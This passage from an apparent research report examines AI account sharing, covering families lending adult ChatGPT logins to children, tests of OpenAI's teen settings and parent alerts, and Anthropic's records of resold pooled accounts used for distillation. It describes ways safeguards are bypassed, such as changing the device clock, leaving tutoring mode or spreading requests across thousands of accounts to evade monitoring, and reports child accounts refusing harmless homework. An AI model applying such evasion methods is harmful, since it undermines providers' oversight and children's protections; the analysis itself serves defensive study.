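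Three of the six profiles are each based on a single family, so they are better read as descriptions of those families than as types that would recur in a larger sample. They do show that families share accounts for different reasons. In the three families that used ChatGPT together, none of the children had their own device, and they rarely used the chatbot alone. One parent in this group said the family tried to share accounts so that the parents could see what their child used it for and talk about it. In an independent family, which did not use its shared account for supervision, one parent explained that everybody knew the password to everything.

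The trusting families fall in between. One parent had no real concerns about ChatGPT because "there are limits built in". It did have limits, but they were the same for everyone. The interviews took place between February and May 2024, when ChatGPT had neither age-restricted accounts nor parental controls, so a child who used a parent's login gave up no teen protections.

Parents were also fairly relaxed about the product. Eight families trusted generative AI more than other technologies, and several parents compared it favourably with social media, which they considered addictive. The researchers thought families who agreed to share an account might be more trusting than most. The parents in the sample were also unusually well educated, and all described themselves as at least slightly familiar with new technology.

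Another weakness is that parents and children sat through the interviews together. A ten-year-old is unlikely to describe a secret late-night conversation with a chatbot while a parent listens. Alzahrani and Sharma held their first interview with parent and child together, at the parent's request, and noticed that the child's answers mirrored the parent's. They then interviewed the other children separately. Their evidence on what children do with shared accounts is therefore more trustworthy than the American evidence, although it comes from only eight children, found by word of mouth and through the researchers' own connections.

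The researchers write that many of the Saudi parents also shared an account with their children to supervise what the children wrote, but they do not give a count. They suggest that parents did this because parental controls were missing or because the parents did not know about them. Telling parents about the controls would help those who had never heard of them, but not those who share a login in order to read the conversations.

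Account sharing also extended beyond the household. One Saudi parent described children giving their login details to classmates, and talked to her child about the privacy risks after it happened. So a parent who shares an account with one child may be sharing it with several, and she can supervise only those she knows about.

### Whether family sharing is a hole or a safeguard

The argument for family sharing as a safeguard is that parents learn things from it, as the Saudi mother did about the bullying. In the Korean study, an interviewee who called themselves half a caretaker for a much younger sister checked how she was using ChatGPT and stepped in when they thought she was using it badly. Parents who read a conversation can also judge it in context better than a classifier can, because they know, for example, whether a question about death follows a history lesson or a funeral.

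Parents can supervise chatbot use only if they pay attention to it. In an autumn 2025 survey of American parents and teenagers, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while about three in ten were not sure. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that about 64 per cent of the teenagers in that survey said they used them. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children between 9 and 17 and found that more than four in ten had never had a parent or guardian talk to them about AI safety.

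These surveys cover all parents, and those who deliberately share a login are probably more attentive than most, since they at least know that their child uses a chatbot. The findings apply better to a parent who left a tablet signed in and forgot about it. That parent never decided to supervise anyone, so there is little reason to expect them to read the chat history.

Teen settings also take effect while the child is typing, whereas a parent usually reads the conversation later. If the son starts a violent roleplay on Tuesday and his mother looks at the history on Sunday, she can talk to him about it but cannot prevent it. He may also have deleted the conversation, as some of the Korean adults did.

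Supervision also has drawbacks for the child. One Korean mother read what her son had written to the chatbot after a scolding and wished she had not seen it. Zhang and colleagues report that the children in one group of families had no interest in a personal account, but the children said this with their parents in the room.

There is no evidence on whether the benefits of sharing an account outweigh the harms. Chen and colleagues included only studies that identified a risk, and they say their review cannot determine the net effect of letting several people use one assistant. None of the three studies of sharing compared children using a parent's account with children using their own accounts. A useful experiment would ask some families to share an adult login and others to link a teenager's account, then compare what the children encountered and what the parents knew about it.

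Until someone runs that experiment, the child's age is the best guide to whether a parent should lend an adult login. Lending one to a teenager in order to supervise them has made little sense since OpenAI introduced teen settings and parental controls. A parent who wants to read the conversations can do so on the teenager's own account. This is just as intrusive, and the teenager may well resent it, but the teen settings stay on.

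OpenAI does not offer accounts to children under 13, so the choice is different for them. Three of the American families usually sat beside the child, which seems a reasonable way to use ChatGPT with a ten-year-old. Handing the child a signed-in tablet and leaving the room is much harder to defend. Some services do provide for younger children, and Alzahrani and Sharma note that Google lets parents manage under-13s' access to Gemini through Family Link, its parental control service.

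#### Designing accounts for several people

Researchers have proposed ways to make shared accounts safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest family profiles that parents can adjust, with reports of a child's questions and a warning when the child gives the chatbot personal information. Song and colleagues suggest indicators of who is active, a place to record house rules, and settings that let each person decide who can read a conversation.

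The two sets of ideas conflict. A private thread is good for a spouse or a colleague, but it would also let a child hide conversations from a parent who shared the account in order to see those conversations. A child's profile would reduce leakage only if the provider applied teen settings to it and the child could not switch to the mother's profile. Chen and colleagues list these proposals as directions for future work, not as responses that researchers have tested.

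Song and colleagues also warn that blocking shared logins may push people towards intermediaries, where privacy and accountability are weaker. This is plausible because most interviewees who used an intermediary had shared other subscriptions before and knew where to look. But they did not observe a crackdown on shared AI accounts, so they could not measure how many people would switch to an intermediary, pay for their own account or give up.

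### How common sharing is

Representative surveys show how many young people use AI much more clearly than whose accounts they use. In the Common Sense Media survey, 86 per cent of children used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. Education Week (2026) reports that 67 per cent of minors in a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, had used a chatbot or AI companion. The Irish Examiner's *Sizable rise in children using AI chatbots* reports that 26 per cent of 8- to 12-year-olds and 36 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds used chatbots in an Irish survey by the charity CyberSafeKids.

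The Irish figure of a quarter of primary school children may include some who borrow an adult's login, since many chatbots require users to be at least 13, but it doesn't measure how many do. Other children may have given a false birth date or may use a service that accepts children, and many may have no account at all. Common Sense Media (2026) points out in its report on the survey that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, and that companies have built AI into products children already use, such as Google Search.

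None of these figures shows whose account the child was using, and combining them cannot show it either. For example, the 86 per cent of American children who use AI cannot meaningfully be multiplied by the 45 per cent of Korean sharers who share with family. The first figure covers children who use any AI product, while the second covers only adults who had already said that they share.

A short survey could supply the missing figure for how many children use someone else's AI account. It could ask children which chatbot they used last, whether it was signed in, and whether the account belonged to them, a parent, a sibling, a friend or a school. It could also ask whether they have access to anyone else's account, because a child who has not yet used a parent's login may still know the password. Asking parents the same questions about their children would help, since Pew's results suggest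 that parents and teenagers would often disagree.

An employee survey would need different wording. "Do you share your account?" prompts people to think of passwords they have given away, and may miss someone who uses a departmental login. It would be better to ask whether anyone else signs in with the same details, and whether the employee knows how many people do. The Korean survey suggests that many would not know.

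### What surveys can contribute to the leakage formula

In the formula leakage = s × r × m, surveys are best suited to measuring s, the share of restricted people who have access to a looser account. None of the studies here measured s, but the existing large surveys could do so by adding a few questions.

If 10 per cent of children in a survey the size of Common Sense Media's, which had 1,204 children, said they could use an adult's account, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way, assuming a simple random sample. A real survey would be somewhat less accurate. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) explains that the polling company invited children through parents on its panel, so the sample depends on which parents join such panels and pass the invitation on. Even so, such an estimate would be much better than having none.

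Surveys give a less precise estimate of r, the share of those people who use the looser account for restricted content. In the same example, only about 120 children would have access to an adult's account. If 20 per cent of them said they had used it for something the teen settings block, the margin of error would be about seven points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 13 and 27 per cent. A survey would need several times as many children to narrow that range much.

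Dishonest answers are a bigger problem than small samples, especially when children receive the questionnaire through a parent. For embarrassing questions, survey researchers sometimes have each child toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads, and answer truthfully on tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal any one child's true answer. If the true rate is 20 per cent, about 60 per cent of children will answer "yes", and researchers can estimate the true rate from that share. But with 120 children, the coin tosses increase the margin of error from seven percentage points to about 17, which is nearly as large as the rate itself.

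Children may also not know whether something they saw was restricted, because a teenager using a mother's account doesn't see the more cautious answer they would have got on a teen account. Surveys can instead ask which topics children discussed, but researchers then have to work out which of those topics the teen settings cover. Thorn found that 29 per cent of minors had turned to chatbots for guidance on a sensitive or intimate matter, but some of these matters, such as puberty, may not be restricted.

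The interviews show that r depends on who might be looking, which a questionnaire would probably miss. The Korean adults held back on accounts they shared with people they knew. A survey should therefore ask children whether anyone checks the account, and estimate r separately for those who say yes.

Surveys are of little help in estimating m, the share of restricted use that no other safeguard stops, because people cannot report how a product would have treated them on a different account.

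## Tests of age checks and parental controls at home

An estimate of m has to come from testing the product instead. Journalists, academics and child-safety groups have tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers several times since OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Most of these tests used accounts that OpenAI already knew belonged to teenagers. A few used accounts registered to adults, which is closer to the case of the family tablet.

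### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI set out its plan for the system in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), where it ranked teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom when these conflict. It started using the software in January 2026. The software combines the age the account holder gave at sign-up with the signals already described, such as conversation topics and times of use. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* calls this age inference because the software uses behaviour rather than a face or a document.

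The company says it defaults to the under-18 experience when it has too little information or is unsure about someone's age. But an adult birth date seems to count for a lot at first, since testers who registered new accounts as 19-year-olds got the adult service straight away.

The software keeps estimating the user's age after sign-up. An account that has had adult settings for a year can move into ChatGPT for Teens if a new estimate suggests the user is a teenager. According to OpenAI, the account holder then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the account stays open with teen protections.

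OpenAI can also reclassify a teen account as belonging to someone aged 18 or over. According to its *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, it then turns off the teen protections, removes the parental controls and stops the safety notices. It tells the linked parent, but the parent cannot reverse a mistake. Only the teenager can complete the age check on their own account, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Semafor points out that teenagers have little incentive to submit their real ages or connect a parent. A teenager whose restrictions were removed by mistake has even less reason to do so.

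### When parent and child use the same account

OpenAI's help pages on age prediction and parental controls contain no rule for a parent and child who share an account. Each account has one age category, which the holder can look up but not edit. The parental controls are designed for a parent and teenager with separate accounts, and each teenager can be linked to at most one parent.

The published rules still allow some predictions about the family tablet. If the mother has verified her age, age prediction is off and will not detect her son's use. If she has not and he uses the tablet once a week, her use will probably outweigh his in the age prediction, as in the earlier example of mixed signals.

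The most awkward case is a son who uses his mother's account so much that the software flags it. She gets an email saying her account now has teen protections. She is 43, so she takes a selfie, and OpenAI restores the adult settings and stops checking. The software had correctly detected a child, but the procedure for correcting mistakes has turned it off for her account. OpenAI could reduce this problem with little effort by asking, before the selfie, whether anyone under 18 uses the account.

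The son could also lose his teen protections if his mother did her office work on his account for several months, because her use might make it look like an adult's. OpenAI does not say how much evidence it needs before it overrides a birth date that makes the account holder under 18, so this may be rare.

### Published error rates

The only published figure for how often the software mistakes minors for adults comes from the press. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that it did so about 12 per cent of the time. *OpenAI's adult mode hits second delay over child safety concerns* (16 March 2026) attributes the figure to OpenAI's own tests. At the time, OpenAI was planning to let verified adults, and accounts it judged to belong to adults, generate erotic content, and some of its staff and advisers objected.

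The 12 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the reports do not explain how long the test accounts had existed, how OpenAI knew the users' real ages, or where it had set the threshold. OpenAI may also have improved the software since. It acknowledges mistakes on its own pages but gives no error rate.

Complaints on Reddit show that the opposite mistake, classing adults as minors, happens, but no one has published a rate for it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adult subscribers who were placed in the teen experience, and suggests that new accounts and late-night use may be among the causes.

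Either error rate is of limited use without the other. Suppose that 1,000 accounts have adult birth dates but 50 of them belong to minors. Software that misses 12 per cent of minors would catch 44 and leave six in the adult service. If it also flagged 5 per cent of the 950 adults, it would move about 48 of them, and more than half of the accounts it moved would belong to adults. OpenAI could miss fewer children by lowering the threshold, but it would then ask more adults for a selfie.

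#### Adult accounts with a child's conversations

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the full risk assessment by its Youth AI Safety Institute, provides the best independent evidence on whether age prediction works. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework, summer camps and needing a parent to drive them around, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen experience or ask for an age check.

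ChatGPT's replies reflected the stated age, but the account's settings did not change. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one reply that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing". There are good reasons not to change an account's settings because of a single sentence, since a novelist may write in a child's voice and a parent may type a question for a child. A week of messages about homework, lockers and puberty is much stronger evidence that the user is a child.

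This result fits poorly with a 12 per cent miss rate. If the software missed each minor with a probability of 0.12, it would miss all three accounts by chance only about once in 600 attempts. The accounts were not fully independent, because the same team ran them with similar scripts, but the result still suggests that the 12 per cent came from easier conditions. The most likely explanation is that the test was too short, since OpenAI's signals include account age and patterns of use, and a week may not be enough to establish a pattern. Adults pretending to be 13 may also write in ways that the software classifies as adult. Either way, a child with a false birth date can apparently spend at least a week in the adult service.

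Detection should be even harder on a shared account, because the testers' accounts contained only a child's conversations, while the son's questions are mixed with his mother's.

### Tests of teen accounts and parental controls

#### Alerts to parents

Common Sense Media also tested OpenAI's alerts to linked parents, as part of a set of more than 4,000 prompts it ran between July and September 2026, about half of them before ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August. In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They played four characters aged between 13 and 17, of whom one was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and although all of them contained explicit disclosures, no parent account received an alert.

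The broader testing produced four alerts. Before the launch, one linked account for a 13-year-old received 990 prompts over several weeks. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, another linked account for a 13-year-old received 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. None of the alerts after the launch gave the time of the conversation.

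OpenAI attributes the lack of alerts on the new accounts to the timing of the tests. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* reports that a spokesperson told NPR the testers "didn't wait long enough to activate the linked accounts". The company told Common Sense Media that a parent and teenager must have been linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and it has since added this to a help page. It told Marketplace that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and kept its conclusion.

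The dispute depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which Common Sense Media does not report. If there were six, the absence of any alert would be strong evidence that alerts are not dependable, but it would not show that they never come. A system that alerted parents in four out of ten such conversations would send no alerts in six conversations about one time in 20. The test dates also matter, because OpenAI switched on alerts for eating disorders only on 10 September, and two of the four characters had eating disorders. Repeating the experiment with a day's wait after linking would be easy and would settle most of the dispute.

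Even if OpenAI is right, the three-hour delay is a weakness, because a worried parent may set up the link on the evening it is needed and would get no alerts until the delay had passed.

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on the severity of one disclosure. That may be right, but the older accounts had also been linked for weeks, so the activation delay could not affect them, and they had received hundreds of crisis prompts, which gave the system many more chances to respond than it had with the new accounts. Testers could separate these explanations by using an account for ordinary homework for a month before disclosing a crisis for the first time. OpenAI also says that trained reviewers look at what its software detects before a parent is alerted, so when no alert arrives, a tester cannot tell whether the software missed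 the message or a reviewer decided against an alert.

Earlier tests also found that alerts were inconsistent. In a father's newspaper test from October 2025, published in Greek in LiFO's *ChatGPT*, an alert arrived 24 hours after a dangerous conversation. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, linked one child account to a parent's inbox and tested seven kinds of risk. They used a language model to write prompts in a child's voice, reworded each up to 15 times to draw out an unsuitable answer, and had people type the final prompts into the child account. Alerts sometimes arrived for physical harm, pornography and health questions, taking four and 12 minutes in two examples. No alerts arrived for hate speech, fraud, malware or invasions of privacy.

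Those four risks triggered no alerts mostly because OpenAI's policy does not list them as reasons for sending one. Ersoz and colleagues reasonably worry that parents who rely on the emails will assume they cover more risks than they do.

#### What teen accounts allow and refuse

The teen settings did better than the alerts. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT refused all romantic and explicitly sexual roleplay before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. But it continued some violent scenes after declining them, and it answered as a partner when a tester asked whether it was cheating on them.

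Among the 201 prompts that most clearly called for crisis help, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33 per cent before the launch to 23 per cent after it, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings did not necessarily cause these changes.

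Ersoz and colleagues found that the current product gave few unsuitable answers, mostly about health and pornography. They also found that the child account refused harmless requests about anatomy homework, historical texts that quote slurs, and protecting a computer from hackers. This overblocking gives a conscientious pupil a reason to borrow a parent's login. Stricter teen settings could therefore increase s, the share of teenagers with access to a looser account, even while working as intended on the teenager's own account.

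Their study used one account, and a language model wrote the prompts. The researchers warn that such prompts do not capture how real children spell, repeat themselves and change the subject. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, a November 2025 evaluation for the Family Online Safety Institute, also relied on one simulated teen account. She reported weaknesses in age checks, delays in enforcing settings, exposure to risky content, and purchases within the chat. Testing one account can reveal a fault but not how often families encounter it. TechRepublic notes that Zhu's evaluation predates ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI still warns that changes to parental settings may not take effect immediately and may apply only to new conversations.

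#### Time and homework limits

Time limits were easy to avoid, even on the correct account. Common Sense Media found that Quiet Hours closed the app, but that a teenager could reopen it by changing a setting on their device, because the schedule follows the device's clock. Parents can also set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in the tutoring mode. A teenager could leave that mode with one small edit, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

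Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat rather than on total use by an account or person, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each question could go all evening without one.

#### What the father's test found

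In October 2025, the father got around the controls in five minutes by switching from the linked account to a new one on the same computer. He also found that a setting to block image generation did not always work. OpenAI had not yet started using age prediction, which is meant to identify teenagers on new accounts, but a later Common Sense Media experiment suggests it would not have identified one within a week.

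His test is the most relevant to account sharing because it showed that the controls don't follow a child who leaves the account. But he used a new account, whereas a parent's account has a subscription, a long history and possibly a completed age check. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes OpenAI's warning that people can bypass its guardrails if they are "intentionally trying to get around them", but the son on the family tablet can bypass them without trying.

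### The missing test: a teenager on an adult's account

No published test appears to have measured what happens when a teenager uses an adult's established account. The nearest test used the 19-year-old accounts to check whether OpenAI would notice the child. Common Sense Media did not report running its crisis and roleplay prompts on those accounts, so the results do not show what the teen settings add. The settings could make a large difference for roleplay and a small one for crisis advice.

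A comparison of answers would measure m. Testers would need a teenager's account, an adult's account with little history, and several adult accounts with months of ordinary use. The accounts with months of use matter because ChatGPT can use saved memories to personalise its answers. If the mother is a nurse and her son asks about tablets from her account, ChatGPT might answer as though a nurse had asked. Teenagers should help write the prompts, for the reason Ersoz and colleagues give, but adults should type them so that no child sees the answers. Testers should send each prompt several times, because answers vary, and the raters should not know which account an answer came from.

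Suppose the testers send 300 prompts and the teen account refuses or softens 200 of them. If the adult accounts answer 90 of those 200 in full, m is 0.45, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Testers should report m separately for roleplay, violence, dieting and self-harm, because an average would hide the differences that matter most to a parent.

A second trial could test whether age prediction detects a child on a shared account. Adult volunteers who had not verified their age would let a tester use their accounts for three months. The tester would work from scripts written by teenagers and produce 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the sessions on each account. With 20 accounts at each level, the researchers would record how many moved to the teen experience and how long it took. If none of the 20 moved at some level, the true detection rate could still be as high as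 14 per cent. The accounts at 0 per cent would show how often the software restricts adults by mistake, and their owners should include teachers and parents of young children. Because OpenAI prohibits account sharing, outside researchers would need its agreement.

OpenAI could get much of the same answer from past sessions. With the users' consent, it could mix sessions from verified adults and known teenagers in different proportions, then run its detection software on them. That would show how quickly detection falls as the child's share of the account shrinks. It would be a better test than one with actors because the sessions would be real, although combining two people's records would not reproduce a household perfectly. OpenAI could publish the results without revealing the signals its software uses.

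### Measures for shared homes

Several measures could help households where people share devices or logins. Each reduces privacy somewhat, and most restrict some adults who should have full access.

| Measure | Cost to privacy | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate profiles under one subscription | The provider learns who lives in the home and which of them are children | Few, mainly adults who open the wrong profile |
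| PIN before sensitive use | Very little | Adults who forget it |
| Face check before sensitive use | High, because adults must show their face repeatedly | Adults who look young, have no camera or refuse |
| Voice recognition on a speaker | The service stores voice patterns, including children's | Visitors, and adults whose voice the speaker fails to recognise |
| Teen settings for people not signed in | Very little directly, though it encourages people to sign in | Every adult who stays signed out |
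| Teen settings for everyone in a group chat with a minor | Adults may learn that somebody in the chat is under 18 | Every adult in that chat |

Separate profiles are the best of these for most families, because they let people share a subscription without sharing settings. They work only if parents set them up and the adult profile has a lock. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* warns that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them. A provider could make setup more likely by asking about children when someone buys a subscription.

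A PIN would protect an account that somebody left open by accident, but not one that a parent lends on purpose. It is hard to decide when to ask for it. Suppose a parent sends 30 messages a day and a filter treats one in 50 as sensitive. The parent would enter the PIN about four times a week, which is tolerable. If the filter flagged one in ten, the parent would enter it three times a day and would probably turn it off. A PIN required only for sensitive topics also would not enforce time limits.

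A face check is harder to share than a PIN, but it is much more intrusive. OpenAI's existing one-time check already puts some adults off. TechRadar quotes a user who threatened to "cancel my subscription and delete my account" if OpenAI asked for a selfie. A check that ran entirely on the family's device would be easier to accept, but it would still only make sense for a few kinds of content, such as the erotic material that OpenAI planned for adults.

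Voice recognition suits smart speakers, which people use without signing in. It is the only measure here that can check who is using the device at every request. But children's voices change, and siblings can sound alike. The sensible default for an unrecognised voice is the child's settings, so adult visitors also get the cautious answers. That is fairly acceptable on a home speaker, because any child in the room can hear the reply. Voice recognition doesn't help with typed conversations, such as those on a family tablet.

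OpenAI applies teen settings by default to people who are not signed in. This is a minor inconvenience for adults, who can sign in to remove the settings, but the default doesn't apply on the family tablet while the mother stays signed in. Signing out automatically on shared devices would put the teen settings into effect, but the mother would have to sign in more often and may respond by saving the password on the tablet.

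When adults and teenagers share a ChatGPT group chat, OpenAI has to decide whose settings apply. Nerdschalk reports that OpenAI has extended its teen safety features to group chats, and according to Tom's Guide's *You can control what your kids see in ChatGPT*, parents can switch group chats off for a linked teenager. The safest rule is to apply teen settings to the whole chat if any member is under 18, because everyone in it sees the same answers. This restricts adults only slightly, since they can open a private chat for the full service. However, the rule depends on accounts, so if a teenage son joins the family's chat from his mother's login, the chat appears to contain only adults. Common Sense Media did not test group chats.

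A parent can also make her own account more cautious before lending it. OpenAI says adults who want additional safety support can choose from the settings available to them. If these include "Reduce sensitive content", turning it on would help with graphic violence and roleplay but would not add the homework reminders or parent alerts. Her son could also turn it off, since he has all her permissions while using her login.

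The most useful change would be to OpenAI's rule that a successful age check ends age prediction. OpenAI could let parents keep age prediction running after verification and use the result to suggest a separate account or turn on the teen settings for that session. Only parents who chose this option would give up any privacy. The software would sometimes mistake them for their children and wrongly restrict them, but entering a PIN could lift the restriction without another selfie. The option would miss short visits, which leave little to detect, and parents who do not know that their child uses the tablet would have no reason to choose it.

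## Provider records and measurements of pooled and resold access

The tests of ChatGPT used a few accounts that the testers controlled. Pooled access is harder to study because one operator may run thousands of accounts for customers who never meet. Evidence on pooled access comes from providers' logs, researchers who bought access from resellers, and login data that criminals posted online.

### What Anthropic counted

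In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

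This technique, called distillation, trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic objected because the three companies had broken its terms and its regional restrictions. Citing national security, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. All of Claude's answers were therefore restricted content for these users, as they are for a 13-year-old.

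The companies got access through commercial resellers, which spread their customers' requests across large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the training requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the operator replaced it.

Anthropic published further figures in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven Chinese AI developers that Anthropic accused of secretly using Claude. The largest campaign was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put the figure at 28 million in June. Some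 of the increase must be later traffic, since the June count could not include July.

The reports give enough detail to calculate the average number of exchanges per account for three of the companies. These averages reflect the use of each account only if the operators spread the exchanges evenly.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 3,500 | May to July | About 470 |
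| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Moonshot AI | 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 6 |

Moonshot's traffic was unusual because it came from the company's own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of their questions to its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. These customers were the actual users of Anthropic's accounts, but they had not tried to bypass any restrictions. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told them. Some of the exchanges Anthropic examined contained sensitive information, which included military and government data according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

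### Why mixing customers weakens limits on each account

In a pool, the operator decides which account carries each request, so an account's history is a sample of what many strangers asked.

Suppose an operator has 20,000 accounts and assigns each request to one of them at random. A customer splits a harmful project into 50 requests that each look harmless. The chance that any account receives two or more of them is about 6 per cent, so a monitor that reads each account's history would almost always see no more than one of the 50 requests in any account. Real operators may keep a customer on one account for longer, which would let the monitor see more of the project.

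Usage caps also fail, because anyone who uses Claude at work could send six requests a day. A cap low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would make the service useless to ordinary customers. Alibaba's accounts were far busier, but a software agent that works all day might also send several hundred requests.

Bans have little effect on a pool of accounts. Closing one of 20,000 accounts removes 0.005 per cent of the operator's capacity, and the customer whose request led to the ban may not notice. When a small company has only one key, a ban cuts off everyone who uses it.

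Google's threat intelligence group reported in 2026 that tools for pooling accounts can hide individual traffic from safety monitoring. One hacking group that Google links to China, and that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, combined accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company could see only part of the group's activity.

### Linking accounts and other defences

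Anthropic's most important defence against pools is to look for links between accounts. It compares features that should differ between customers, such as payment details, timing and the wording of requests. If hundreds of accounts share several of these features, Anthropic can treat the accounts as one customer. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. According to Exame, Alibaba's accounts all used the same fixed instruction, which let Anthropic attribute them to a single campaign.

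Limits can work when applied to a group of linked accounts even if they fail on single accounts. Alibaba's 470 exchanges per account per day add up to more than 1.6 million a day across the group, more than any ordinary customer would send.

Linking shows the provider which accounts have the same operator, but not who sent each request. In a mixed pool, the provider can close every account or none, but it cannot give a student and a model developer different limits. Links can also be false. Students at one university may share a network, and a parent may pay for three subscriptions with the same card, so a provider should look for several matching features before it acts.

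The method links the accounts that one operator runs in a pool, so it doesn't help with the family tablet, where the mother and son share a single account.

Anthropic also looks for patterns in the requests. One request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it, all testing the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. This helps detect distillation, which needs many similar answers, but it is much less likely to identify a reseller's ordinary customers, whose requests look like anyone else's.

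The company has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Okta, which sells login software, reports in *Free tokens for sale* that AI and cloud companies give start-ups large free credits, and that some resellers say they can afford their prices because of these credits. Okta also notes that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some new customers for an identity document and a live selfie. These checks make every fraudulent account more expensive to open, but a real person can still pass one and hand over the login.

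Finally, Anthropic shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This is useful because a group can pool accounts from several companies, as one did with three. However, a customer whom one company wrongly flags may come under suspicion at others.

Covert detection can also anger the public. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that from April 2026 Anthropic's programming tool secretly checked whether people connecting through an intermediary server had links to China, and sent the result to the company in disguised form. A Reddit user discovered the check, many people were angry, and Anthropic withdrew it. An open check would have been easier to defend but also easier for resellers to avoid.

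None of these defences is likely to end the trade. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that stopping the trade completely is very hard but slowing it is worthwhile. Lawfare expects sellers to adapt to any government restriction short of an outright ban because there is so much money in it.

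### How far to trust the counts

The accused companies have said little in reply. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three companies named in February had responded by the time it published. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax later did not respond to CNBC, according to Adevărul. Their lack of response is not an admission, but nobody has offered a rival account of the traffic.

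Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders cannot inspect that evidence. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses, and its February announcement used the findings to argue for American controls on chip exports. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics saw the accusations as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead by encouraging tighter regulation of Chinese rivals. Fortune (2026) treated the accusations as allegations.

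The American government has supported the general claim. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a joint report by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency. The report named six Chinese companies that had been extracting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. This confirms that the practice goes beyond one provider, although the agencies may have relied partly on the providers' own records.

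I would put more trust in the pattern than in the totals.

 

Anthropic can count only the accounts it detects, and its methods are best at finding large, repetitive campaigns. Somebody who buys resold access to write essays leaves few traces, so the records probably overstate the share of resold traffic used to train rival models. Calculating a rate from the 24,000 accounts would require the total number of Claude accounts. None of the figures measure how often families or colleagues share a login.

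A provider could estimate how much resold access it fails to detect by buying access from a range of resellers and sending requests that contain a hidden marker. If 200 marked requests arrived through 200 different accounts, and the provider had already flagged 120 of those accounts, its detection rate for these resellers would be about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about seven points. An outside auditor could choose the resellers and publish the result without revealing how the detection works.

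### What buyers receive from shadow APIs

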